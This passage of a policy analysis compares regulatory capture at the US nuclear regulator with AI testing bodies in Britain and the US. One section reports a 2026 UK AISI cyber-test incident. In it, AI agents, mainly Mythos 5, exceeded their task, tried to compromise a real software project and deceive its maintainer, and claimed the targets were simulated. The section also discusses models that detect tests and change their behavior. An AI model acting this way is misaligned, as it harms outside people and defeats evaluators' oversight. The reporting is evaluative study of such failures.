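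Critics sharply attacked the AEC for both promoting and regulating nuclear power (Schaefer 2002, *Regulating the NRC*). The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Its research and promotion work went to a new energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Its licensing and inspection work, along with its regulatory staff, went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975 under five commissioners.

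### What the Kemeny Commission found

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. For more than two hours the operators did not realize what was happening. They cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted.

President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, a mathematician and college president. It examined the NRC as well as the plant. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry." The Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing that it had not put safety first, and that it could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organization, staff and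 attitudes.

When a safety problem affected several plants, NRC staff could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, asked for more study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before Three Mile Island Unit 2 began commercial operation. The staff classed this as a generic issue, and the NRC licensed the unit two years later with the issue unresolved.

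Another label, "safety-related," determined which parts of a plant the NRC reviewed and inspected, and the utility made the first decision about which parts qualified. The relief valve at Unit 2 did not qualify because a second valve behind it could block the flow, and the second valve was excluded because the relief valve was in front of it.

The industry also resisted new requirements. From 1975 the NRC considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose an accident, but the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, opposed the proposal, which then stalled. During the accident, the control room could not display the full range of core temperatures, which added to the confusion.

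Inspectors relied heavily on the companies too. Shortly before the accident, the NRC's main inspector for the plant completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment.

The NRC had received a warning about the operators' mistake. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, had also interrupted the emergency water supply. An NRC publication about the incident left out the interruption and classed the incident as a valve malfunction. An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to get colleagues to take the issue seriously, then went directly to two commissioners and met them one week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

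Only some of these failures look like capture. The delay to the instruments comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because an industry body deliberately opposed a safety requirement and held it up. Government auditors had also found the NRC reducing some fines to spare companies financial hardship. But the inspector's warning seems to have had no effect because the NRC's offices shared little information, so nobody in the industry had to suppress it.

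Dividing the AEC also did not remove the pressure on reviewers to avoid ordering expensive changes. The NRC carried out its full safety review only when a plant was nearly ready to operate. By then the company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and a major change was expensive.

### Davis-Besse and the shutdown order

Davis-Besse became the center of a much bigger dispute in 2001. A steel lid about six inches thick, called the reactor head, covers the plant's reactor vessel. 69 tubes called nozzles pass through the lid to guide the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. If a crack ran all the way around a nozzle, the pressure could eject the nozzle, and coolant would escape through the hole.

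In early 2001 operators found cracks that ran partly around nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. That August the NRC wrote to the operators of all 69 American plants with this type of reactor. It proposed that the 12 most vulnerable plants inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. By late November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 without an inspection date the NRC had accepted. An inspection required shutting down the reactor, and the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for March 30, 2002.

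The NRC strongly suspected that Davis-Besse's nozzles were cracked. The other six plants supplied by the same manufacturer had all found cracks. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year. In a memo sent with the draft on November 16, the director of reactor regulation wrote that without inspections "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured."

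According to the NRC Inspector General's report *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a senior NRC manager called FirstEnergy's president on about November 27, told him about the draft order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it. FirstEnergy sent a list that afternoon, offering to shut the reactor down on February 16, run it slightly cooler until then (598°F instead of 605°F) and take some extra precautions.

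The next day, between 12 and 16 NRC staff members met to discuss the offer. Three voted to go ahead with the shutdown order. The manager who had called the meeting then held a second vote on the narrower question of whether a nozzle ejection or another serious safety event was likely before February 16. Everyone agreed that it was not.

These questions differ, because someone who put the chance of an accident at one in a thousand could honestly call it unlikely and still consider the risk too high for a reactor. But the three dissenters told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and the NRC never issued the order. Its staff acknowledged that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles.

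After the February shutdown, FirstEnergy found 24 cracks in five nozzles. In March it found that boric acid had eaten through the reactor head beside one nozzle, leaving a cavity about five inches long and up to five inches wide. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the coolant. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and that it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

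### The argument over FirstEnergy's costs

The Inspector General found that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The company had told the NRC what an extra shutdown would cost. It had also raised concerns about the region's winter electricity supply, a shortage of inspection equipment and the additional radiation inspectors would receive.

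The NRC had made reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" one of its official goals, so its staff thought it proper to consider the company's costs. The Inspector General also concluded that the staff had come to expect absolute proof of a safety problem before ordering a shutdown, although the law required only a lack of "reasonable assurance" that the plant was safe. Proof was especially hard to get at Davis-Besse, because the best way to get it was the inspection that FirstEnergy wanted to postpone.

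Some officials had worried about defending an order in court. But FirstEnergy's president had told the director that if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced, a telephone call would be enough to get the plant to shut down voluntarily before December 31.

The five commissioners rejected most of this. In a reply on their behalf, the chairman, Meserve (2003), called four of the five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" and accepted part of the fifth. The commissioners argued that

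- the staff considered costs only after agreeing unanimously that a short delay posed no significant safety concern,
- the December deadline had always allowed a plant to justify a later date,
- the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so, and
- the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted.

They thought it unfair to judge the decision by corrosion the staff had not known about. But they accepted that the staff should have documented its reasons sooner, since the NRC did not send FirstEnergy a written safety rationale until a year later.

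Meserve was right that the cavity does not prove the decision was wrong when the staff made it, but the accurate prediction about the cracks does not settle the question either. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even its flawed estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft lacked balance and rejected a recommendation to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions.

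The case comes close to captured conduct, because the NRC dropped its draft order after hearing from the company. FirstEnergy had made a new offer, but some senior NRC managers doubted that its earlier date and lower temperature had any significant value, and the Inspector General found no written analysis from the time of how much they reduced the risk. This looks like weak capture at most, though, because the officials who weighed FirstEnergy's costs were following a published goal of their agency and got the company to shut down six weeks earlier than it wanted.

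The NRC's dependence on FirstEnergy's data made matters worse. According to CBS News, William Travers, the NRC's executive director, objected that GAO had overlooked how much the agency depends on operators to tell the truth. The NRC said FirstEnergy had given it inaccurate and incomplete information about the reactor head, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to settle a federal criminal case over its statements.

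Deception contributed to the problem, but GAO also found that the NRC's own inspectors had known about clogged air filters and boric acid deposits on the reactor vessel head without recognizing what they meant. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

The effect of the six extra weeks is uncertain. GAO thought the corrosion had probably developed over several years, in which case an inspection in December would have found a cavity almost as large. According to the NRC, a later analysis concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, the delay was more dangerous and the NRC's earlier inspectors were less to blame. However, FirstEnergy had commissioned the analysis for a dispute with its insurer, so the company had a financial interest in the conclusion.

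### The industry's own inspectors

The utilities responded to Three Mile Island by creating a second overseer in 1979, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they have funded ever since. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public never sees the grades, but INPO shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it. A poor grade can also raise the plant's insurance premiums.

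Rees (1994) argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that the industry's self-regulation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked surprisingly well. After 1979, utilities believed that another meltdown anywhere could ruin all of them, so each had a strong interest in how the others ran their plants. INPO drew on this shared fear to set common standards and enforce them through peer pressure.

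In Rees's account, the success depended on unusual conditions. The industry was small, and its members ran similar plants. Most were regional monopolies, so they could share what they learned without helping a competitor. They also had a government regulator behind them.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator mattered. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left.

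Some evidence supports Rees's view. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's effects and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Davis-Besse is a counterexample, since neither INPO nor the NRC noticed the corrosion in time.

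Another objection is that INPO's secrecy prevents the public from checking whether it is too lenient, although confidentiality may encourage companies to admit mistakes to one another. An advocacy group sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make such information public.

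Rees's conditions may also be weakening. In the subtitle of his 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, asked why the model works and "why can't it be replicated." The model may now be hard to extend even within the nuclear industry. Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a Department of Energy program to test new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Many of these startups have never built a reactor, and they tend to see INPO as more red tape.

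The NRC relies on INPO for some of its work, including overseeing how plant operators are trained. The two bodies also jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States accounts for its nuclear safety to other countries. The NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees is right, cutting inspections for that reason is risky, because INPO's influence over its members depends on a strong regulator behind it.

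### Fees, deadlines and a dismissed commissioner

Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, a comparison with Japan written soon after Fukushima, raised two further concerns about the NRC. Industry fees supplied about 90 percent of its money, and its staff often took jobs in the industry. One commissioner had voted on a matter that benefited three nuclear companies while negotiating for a job with two of them.

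The fees are less worrying than they sound. The law requires companies to pay them, and Congress decides how much the NRC can spend, so an operator can't cut off its funding after an unwelcome finding. Until 2024, the NRC stood as follows on the six conditions.

| Condition | NRC, 1975–2024 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access and data | Partly present | Strong legal powers, but heavy reliance on operators' records |
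| Staff | Partly present | Regular movement into industry jobs |
| Expertise | Partly present | It built its own risk models, but missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse |
| Home | Absent | Separate from the agencies that promoted nuclear power |
| Cooperation | Absent | Compulsory licensing and inspection |
| Worldview | Partly present | Promotional attitudes in 1979; later, open disputes with operators alongside concern for their costs |

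Since then, elected officials have pushed the NRC to approve reactors faster. The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with large majorities from both parties, lowered fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include a commitment to regulate efficiently and not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

President Trump went much further in May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The order also directed the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Other orders that month let the Energy Secretary approve some advanced reactors, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025) reported.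 Trump aimed to quadruple nuclear power production within 25 years.

In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said Trump fired him "without cause." A White House spokesperson said that organizations are more effective "when leaders are rowing in the same direction."

The new rules began to arrive in the fall of 2026. In October the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies support license applications with test data from Energy and Defense department reactor programs. Companies must still show that their own designs meet the NRC's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Another rule is meant to resolve most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months, Newsroom America reported.

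In November the NRC narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that, before Three Mile Island, had asked for more study of accidents. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a new focus on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman supported the change. The value of the change will depend on who decides what is significant, since in 1976 NRC staff set aside the panel's concerns about a fairly conventional plant.

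### Political control or industry capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that the industry caused the change, and there is some evidence of this. Brookings reported that the nuclear industry spent nearly $54 million lobbying Congress in 2010. In December 2024 a reactor startup, Last Energy, joined Texas and Utah in suing the NRC to free some small reactors from its licensing rules.

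But much of the nuclear field disliked Hanson's dismissal. The American Nuclear Society (2025), which represents nuclear engineers and scientists, warned that removing commissioners arbitrarily could create uncertainty and delay new reactors. In *Trump’s NRC firing raises alarms at pro-nuclear and watchdog groups alike*, Martucci (2025) found that supporters of nuclear power also worried about public trust in the agency. Companies that want to build reactors need fast approvals, but they also need investors and neighbors to trust those approvals.

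Elected officials also have a legitimate say in defining the public interest. An NRC that follows the ADVANCE Act is serving that interest by Carpenter's benchmark, which is statutory intent. The dismissal is harder to defend by that benchmark, because the 1974 law let a president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Yet presidential control doesn't always threaten safety. The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could remove. It hoped clearer leadership would make the agency take safety more seriously, whereas the 2025 orders were mainly meant to add reactors and speed up approvals.

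On present evidence, therefore, political control describes the NRC's situation better than industry capture does. But that control has partly restored the combination of promotion and regulation that Congress ended in 1974. The White House now promotes nuclear power while choosing the NRC's leaders and reviewing its rules, and the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's promotional work, can approve some reactors itself. This changes the NRC's "home" grade from absent to partly present.

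This distinction matters because the remedies differ, and it also applies to White House influence over AI testing. Limits on taking industry jobs would not have protected Hanson. Commissioners who can lose their posts for disagreeing with the president need secure terms that the courts will enforce. Without them, they face much the same career risk as NISA's officials did.

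## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier AI models, often before their release, with the developers' consent. The NRC's power to refuse a license gives presidents and companies a reason to fight over it. AISI has no such power, but it still became the subject of a political dispute in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until US agencies had tested them.

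### Origin, budget and legal position

The institute began as a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, it has since received about £66 million a year in public money, and Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT reported that in 2025–26 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models.

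No act of Parliament created the institute, so ministers can change its purpose at any time. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other parts of his department.

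The narrower focus suited developers in one respect, because they already test their own models for several of the dangers that remained. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named this kind of agenda-setting more often than any other channel of industry influence. But Kyle also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed," and he still included among its concerns the possibility that models could become dangerous without anyone misusing them. Politics explains the change at least as well. Three days before the announcement, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had criticized excessive worry about AI safety.

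A minister changed the institute's stated purpose with an announcement and a letter. That purpose is the nearest thing the institute has to a statute, so the ease of changing it is a weakness whatever the minister's motive.

### Access by agreement

The institute gets access to models through voluntary agreements. DSIT says it has secured them with "the major frontier developers." Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported that Microsoft has also signed one. The agreements can give the institute more access than a paying customer gets. For some cybersecurity tests, it has used versions of models with safeguards switched off, which shows what a model could do if someone got around its protections. An embedded assessor might still have much more access, including to training records, staff and documents.

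The arrangement worked well for the institute in the first half of 2026. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

However, the institute has no legal remedy when a developer declines. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on time that September without giving it to the institute first, and faced no penalty. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. The Cabinet Office responded only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic."

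Some members of Parliament want to change the institute's voluntary approach to testing. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the institute's testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualized images. She asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that some of the images were already illegal and that talks on further policy continued. Compulsory testing might not have prevented the images either, because a body that can only test cannot make a company fix what it finds.

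### The White House request

Politico reported on September 24, 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan notes. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said the US made the request "because they're American companies" and that this had been US policy for every new frontier model.

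The earlier events fit this account only loosely. Over the summer, the US had temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's models after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic then limited Mythos 5.1 to American organizations, saying it was working with the US government to expand access. But according to Jones, the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model that same week. Either the US had already finished its own review of Astra, or it was applying the policy less consistently than the official claimed.

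On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to these releases and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had held back in a month. Neither company confirmed this.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction, so American developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a softer stance toward international work on AI safety. On October 9, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reported that the British government was preparing to call for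 international regulation.

The episode looks more like political control than industry capture, as does the recent pressure on the NRC. But in this case the pressure came from a foreign government, which British voters cannot remove and British law does not bind. A UK law requiring developers to provide their models would help against a reluctant company, but a company given conflicting British and American orders would probably obey the government that controls its exports.

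The risk of losing access for political reasons also changes the institute's incentives. Under the formula *qdV*/(1 − *d*) for the expected loss from publishing a harsh report, an evaluator with *V* = 1, *d* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.25 expects to lose the value of one round of access. Suppose there is also a 25 percent chance each round that a government will end its access, whatever it publishes. That lowers *d* to 0.6 and the expected loss to about 0.38. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an evaluator gains less from flattering a developer that can't guarantee access in return. But an institute that needs American companies to argue its case in Washington has a new reason to stay on good terms with them.

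### Staff, pay and expertise

Several of the institute's senior figures came from developers or had invested in them. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, and agreed to sell his personal holdings in developers when he took over the taskforce in June 2023. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI that year. She became the institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, the prime minister's adviser on AI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, joined from Google DeepMind in 2024 and had earlier worked at OpenAI. The current director, Henry de Zoete, came from politics and had advised Sunak on AI.

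The best-known move in the other direction is that of Sunak, the former prime minister, who took advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 while still a member of Parliament. Britain's rules for former ministers barred him from lobbying the government for the companies during his first two years out of office. He no longer controlled the institute, so the appointments provide little evidence about its decisions, but its staff can see from them what sort of career is available afterward. The general rules for civil servants let a department delay a move to a private company or attach conditions to it, but they don't prevent such moves altogether.

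Ordinary civil service pay would attract few people with experience at a developer, so the institute adds a special allowance for technical staff and has advertised total salaries of roughly £65,000 to £145,000. That is high for the British government, but developers in London offer experienced researchers considerably more, often including shares, so the institute has to rely partly on people who care more about the work than the money. This may protect it a little against capture, since someone who has already turned down a developer's salary is less likely to be influenced by the prospect of one.

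In testing, at least, the gap in expertise has narrowed considerably. Unlike NISA, the institute writes its own tests instead of accepting the industry's. It also built Inspect, a free software platform for evaluating AI models, which DSIT calls an international reference point. Its staff can find dangerous flaws that developers missed, as they did with GPT-5 in 2025. They also publish their methods. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from April, describes how the institute tests alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its makers and users intend. Four of the paper's five authors also worked on the institute's investigation of Mythos 5 six months later, so the institute had kept much of that team.

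The institute knows less about how developers train their models, and depends largely on what the developers choose to tell it. It has also made mistakes in setting up its own tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect a test and change their behavior, and argues that even full access to their weights and training logs does not solve this. If so, better engineers or wider access would help the institute, or any other evaluator, only up to a point.

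### A home among AI's promoters

DSIT tested AI models for danger while trying to attract the companies that made them. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, told a committee that her "first priority" was to use science and technology to grow the economy, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In November 2025 her department set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI. It also designated the first AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centers.

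The British government also signed cooperation agreements with three of the developers whose models the institute tests:

- **Anthropic, February 2025.** The two sides would explore how Claude could improve public services. The government announced the agreement on the day it renamed the institute.
- **OpenAI, July 2025.** The agreement covered the use of AI in public services and possible investment in British data centers, along with more sharing of technical information with the institute.
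- **Google DeepMind, December 2025.** The company offered British scientists early use of some of its research tools, planned an automated laboratory in the UK and agreed to do more safety research with the institute.

These agreements do not legally bind either side, and they make some of the institute's research easier. But they mean that a damaging finding could embarrass a company that ministers hope to get investment and services from. Like Japan's METI, DSIT had to weigh safety against its other work. The pressure on NISA was probably stronger, though, because Japanese officials had assured courts and the public that the reactors were safe. The British government has not vouched for the safety of Claude or ChatGPT in that way, so its own reputation is less at risk.

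AI developers also contribute some money to the institute's research program. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first backers of the Alignment Project, a fund the institute launched in July 2025 to give grants to outside researchers. OpenAI added £5.6 million in early 2026, when the fund totaled about £27 million. The institute pays for its own testing from its public budget, so developers could influence which research questions get funded more easily than what the institute reports about a particular model.

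In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector use of AI, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. A new AI Taskforce in the closely linked Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet would "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. The Sovereign AI Unit went to the business department, as a minister confirmed in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

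Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the change a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. Dunlop argued that DSIT could consider AI as a whole, and that splitting its work among three departments would make coordination harder. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko warned that a reorganization takes about 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models.

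Those are real drawbacks, but a reorganization can also protect a safety body by separating it from the people who promote an industry, as the American and Japanese nuclear reforms did. Burnham's reform does this only in part. It moves the unit that invests in AI companies away from the institute, but leaves the institute beside officials whose job is to spread the use of AI.

| Condition | Grade | Main evidence |
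|---|---|---|
| Access and data | Present | Developers supply the models and can withhold them, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 |
| Staff | Partly present | Leading scientists came from developers; civil service rules can delay moves back |
| Expertise | Partly present | It designs its own tests and finds flaws developers missed, but knows less about training |
| Home | Present | It sits with AI strategy and adoption in the Cabinet Office |
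| Cooperation | Present | No law requires developers to take part |
| Worldview | Partly present | Close ties and joint research, alongside public disagreement |

The last grade is debatable. Ministers describe the developers as partners, and in March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that "close collaboration" helped the institute to share information and reduce risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But Hogarth had called for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI" before he became chair, so the institute did not start out sharing the developers' view of their work.

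### What the institute published after its own test went wrong

During a cybersecurity test on July 28, 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Some of the AI agents had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organizations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to compromise a real software project and deceive its maintainer. The institute contained the incident within about an hour and found no resulting harm. It disclosed the incident a week later in its *Incident Report*.

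The institute had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unauthorized action in 10 of those runs. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unauthorized action in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That leaves one such run among the other models' 79.

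The disclosure was embarrassing for everyone involved, because it named two companies whose cooperation the institute needs and exposed the institute's own errors. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no live monitoring that could have caught the behavior sooner. It had also misconfigured some of the tests, so agents wrongly concluded they could not solve the task within its limits. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) quotes the institute's admission that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour."

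The institute blamed both its own setup and the models. It admitted that the setup was faulty but added that this did not fully explain what happened, since some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. It could have protected itself by blaming only the models, or protected Anthropic and other developers by blaming only the setup.

It then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation, studied the model's reasoning and asked it about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar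 but less prominent problems in other companies' models.

These findings weaken the most obvious excuse for the model's behavior, that it thought no real people were involved. The researchers advise other evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. If evaluators follow that advice, developers will find it harder to dismiss an alarming result as an artifact of testing.

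Anthropic published its own assessment the same day, October 23, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty." Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they had realized they were in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI (2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. The disagreement matters commercially because better training would mean Anthropic had made progress on the problem, while test awareness would mean the newer models might still misbehave in real use.

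The institute acted here in nearly the opposite way to the Atomic Energy Commission, which in the 1960s shelved an alarming study of reactor accidents for years. The institute published quickly, named the developers and publicly disagreed with one of them while its future access was uncertain. But the incident had affected outsiders, so hiding it would have been risky, and Anthropic had chosen to discuss its model's failure openly. The institute has not yet faced a clear public test in which a developer wants to hide a finding that nobody else could discover.

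## The US government's AI testing center

The UK institute's American counterpart tests many of the same models, but since June 2026 White House officials have restricted what it can publish about them. It is a small unit of the US Commerce Department, and its main job has always been to test frontier models with the developers' consent. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026.

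### A tester in a department that promotes AI

The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency responsible for technical standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first renaming as a break with "censorship and regulations," as Mitchell recalled in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The center kept testing models, although observers had expected it to turn from safety toward speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The second new name includes "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

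Commerce exists to help American business grow. Another of its new offices is meant to be the main "gateway" for exporting American AI, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). Lutnick also designated the testing center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) contrasts that role with that of an independent evaluator.

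Any testing body has to deal with companies, so the phrase isn't damning by itself. Commerce also acted against a developer in the summer of 2026, when it temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's models. But Commerce would have to back any harsh finding, and it also wants American AI to sell abroad. Japan's METI was in a similar position, since it wanted reactors to be safe and also wanted more of them.

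### What the agreements allow

The center gets access to models through voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The agreements let the center test models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, some of which may take place in classified facilities. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

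NIST described the improvements that follow from these tests as voluntary, so a developer can receive a worrying result and release the model anyway. The announcement contained nothing about a right to publish findings. Later that month, Commerce removed the section of its website about the new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

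The center's access has not given it much influence. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the export ban, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that these tests had little effect on the decision to impose the ban, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

According to the same analysis, OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American center. The comparison may be unfair, because the center could have passed its findings to the companies or other agencies in secret. But outsiders can't tell whether the center is finding flaws privately or missing them.

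### Money and expertise

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reports that Congress gives the center $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. On that count, the UK institute has almost six times the center's funding, and it has more than three times the staff. One House bill would raise the center's budget to $20 million and write its role into law. A more ambitious draft would authorize $100 million and have the center license private auditors.

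The center has a small but well-regarded staff. In July its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI. The center still depends on industry for some of its tests.

One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measures how much a model helps a user with work that could serve good or bad ends. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, developed it under a February 2025 research agreement with the center. A Scale official told FedScoop that the government chose the subject because it had the security expertise, and that Scale supplied the skill in building tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta, which trains frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025.

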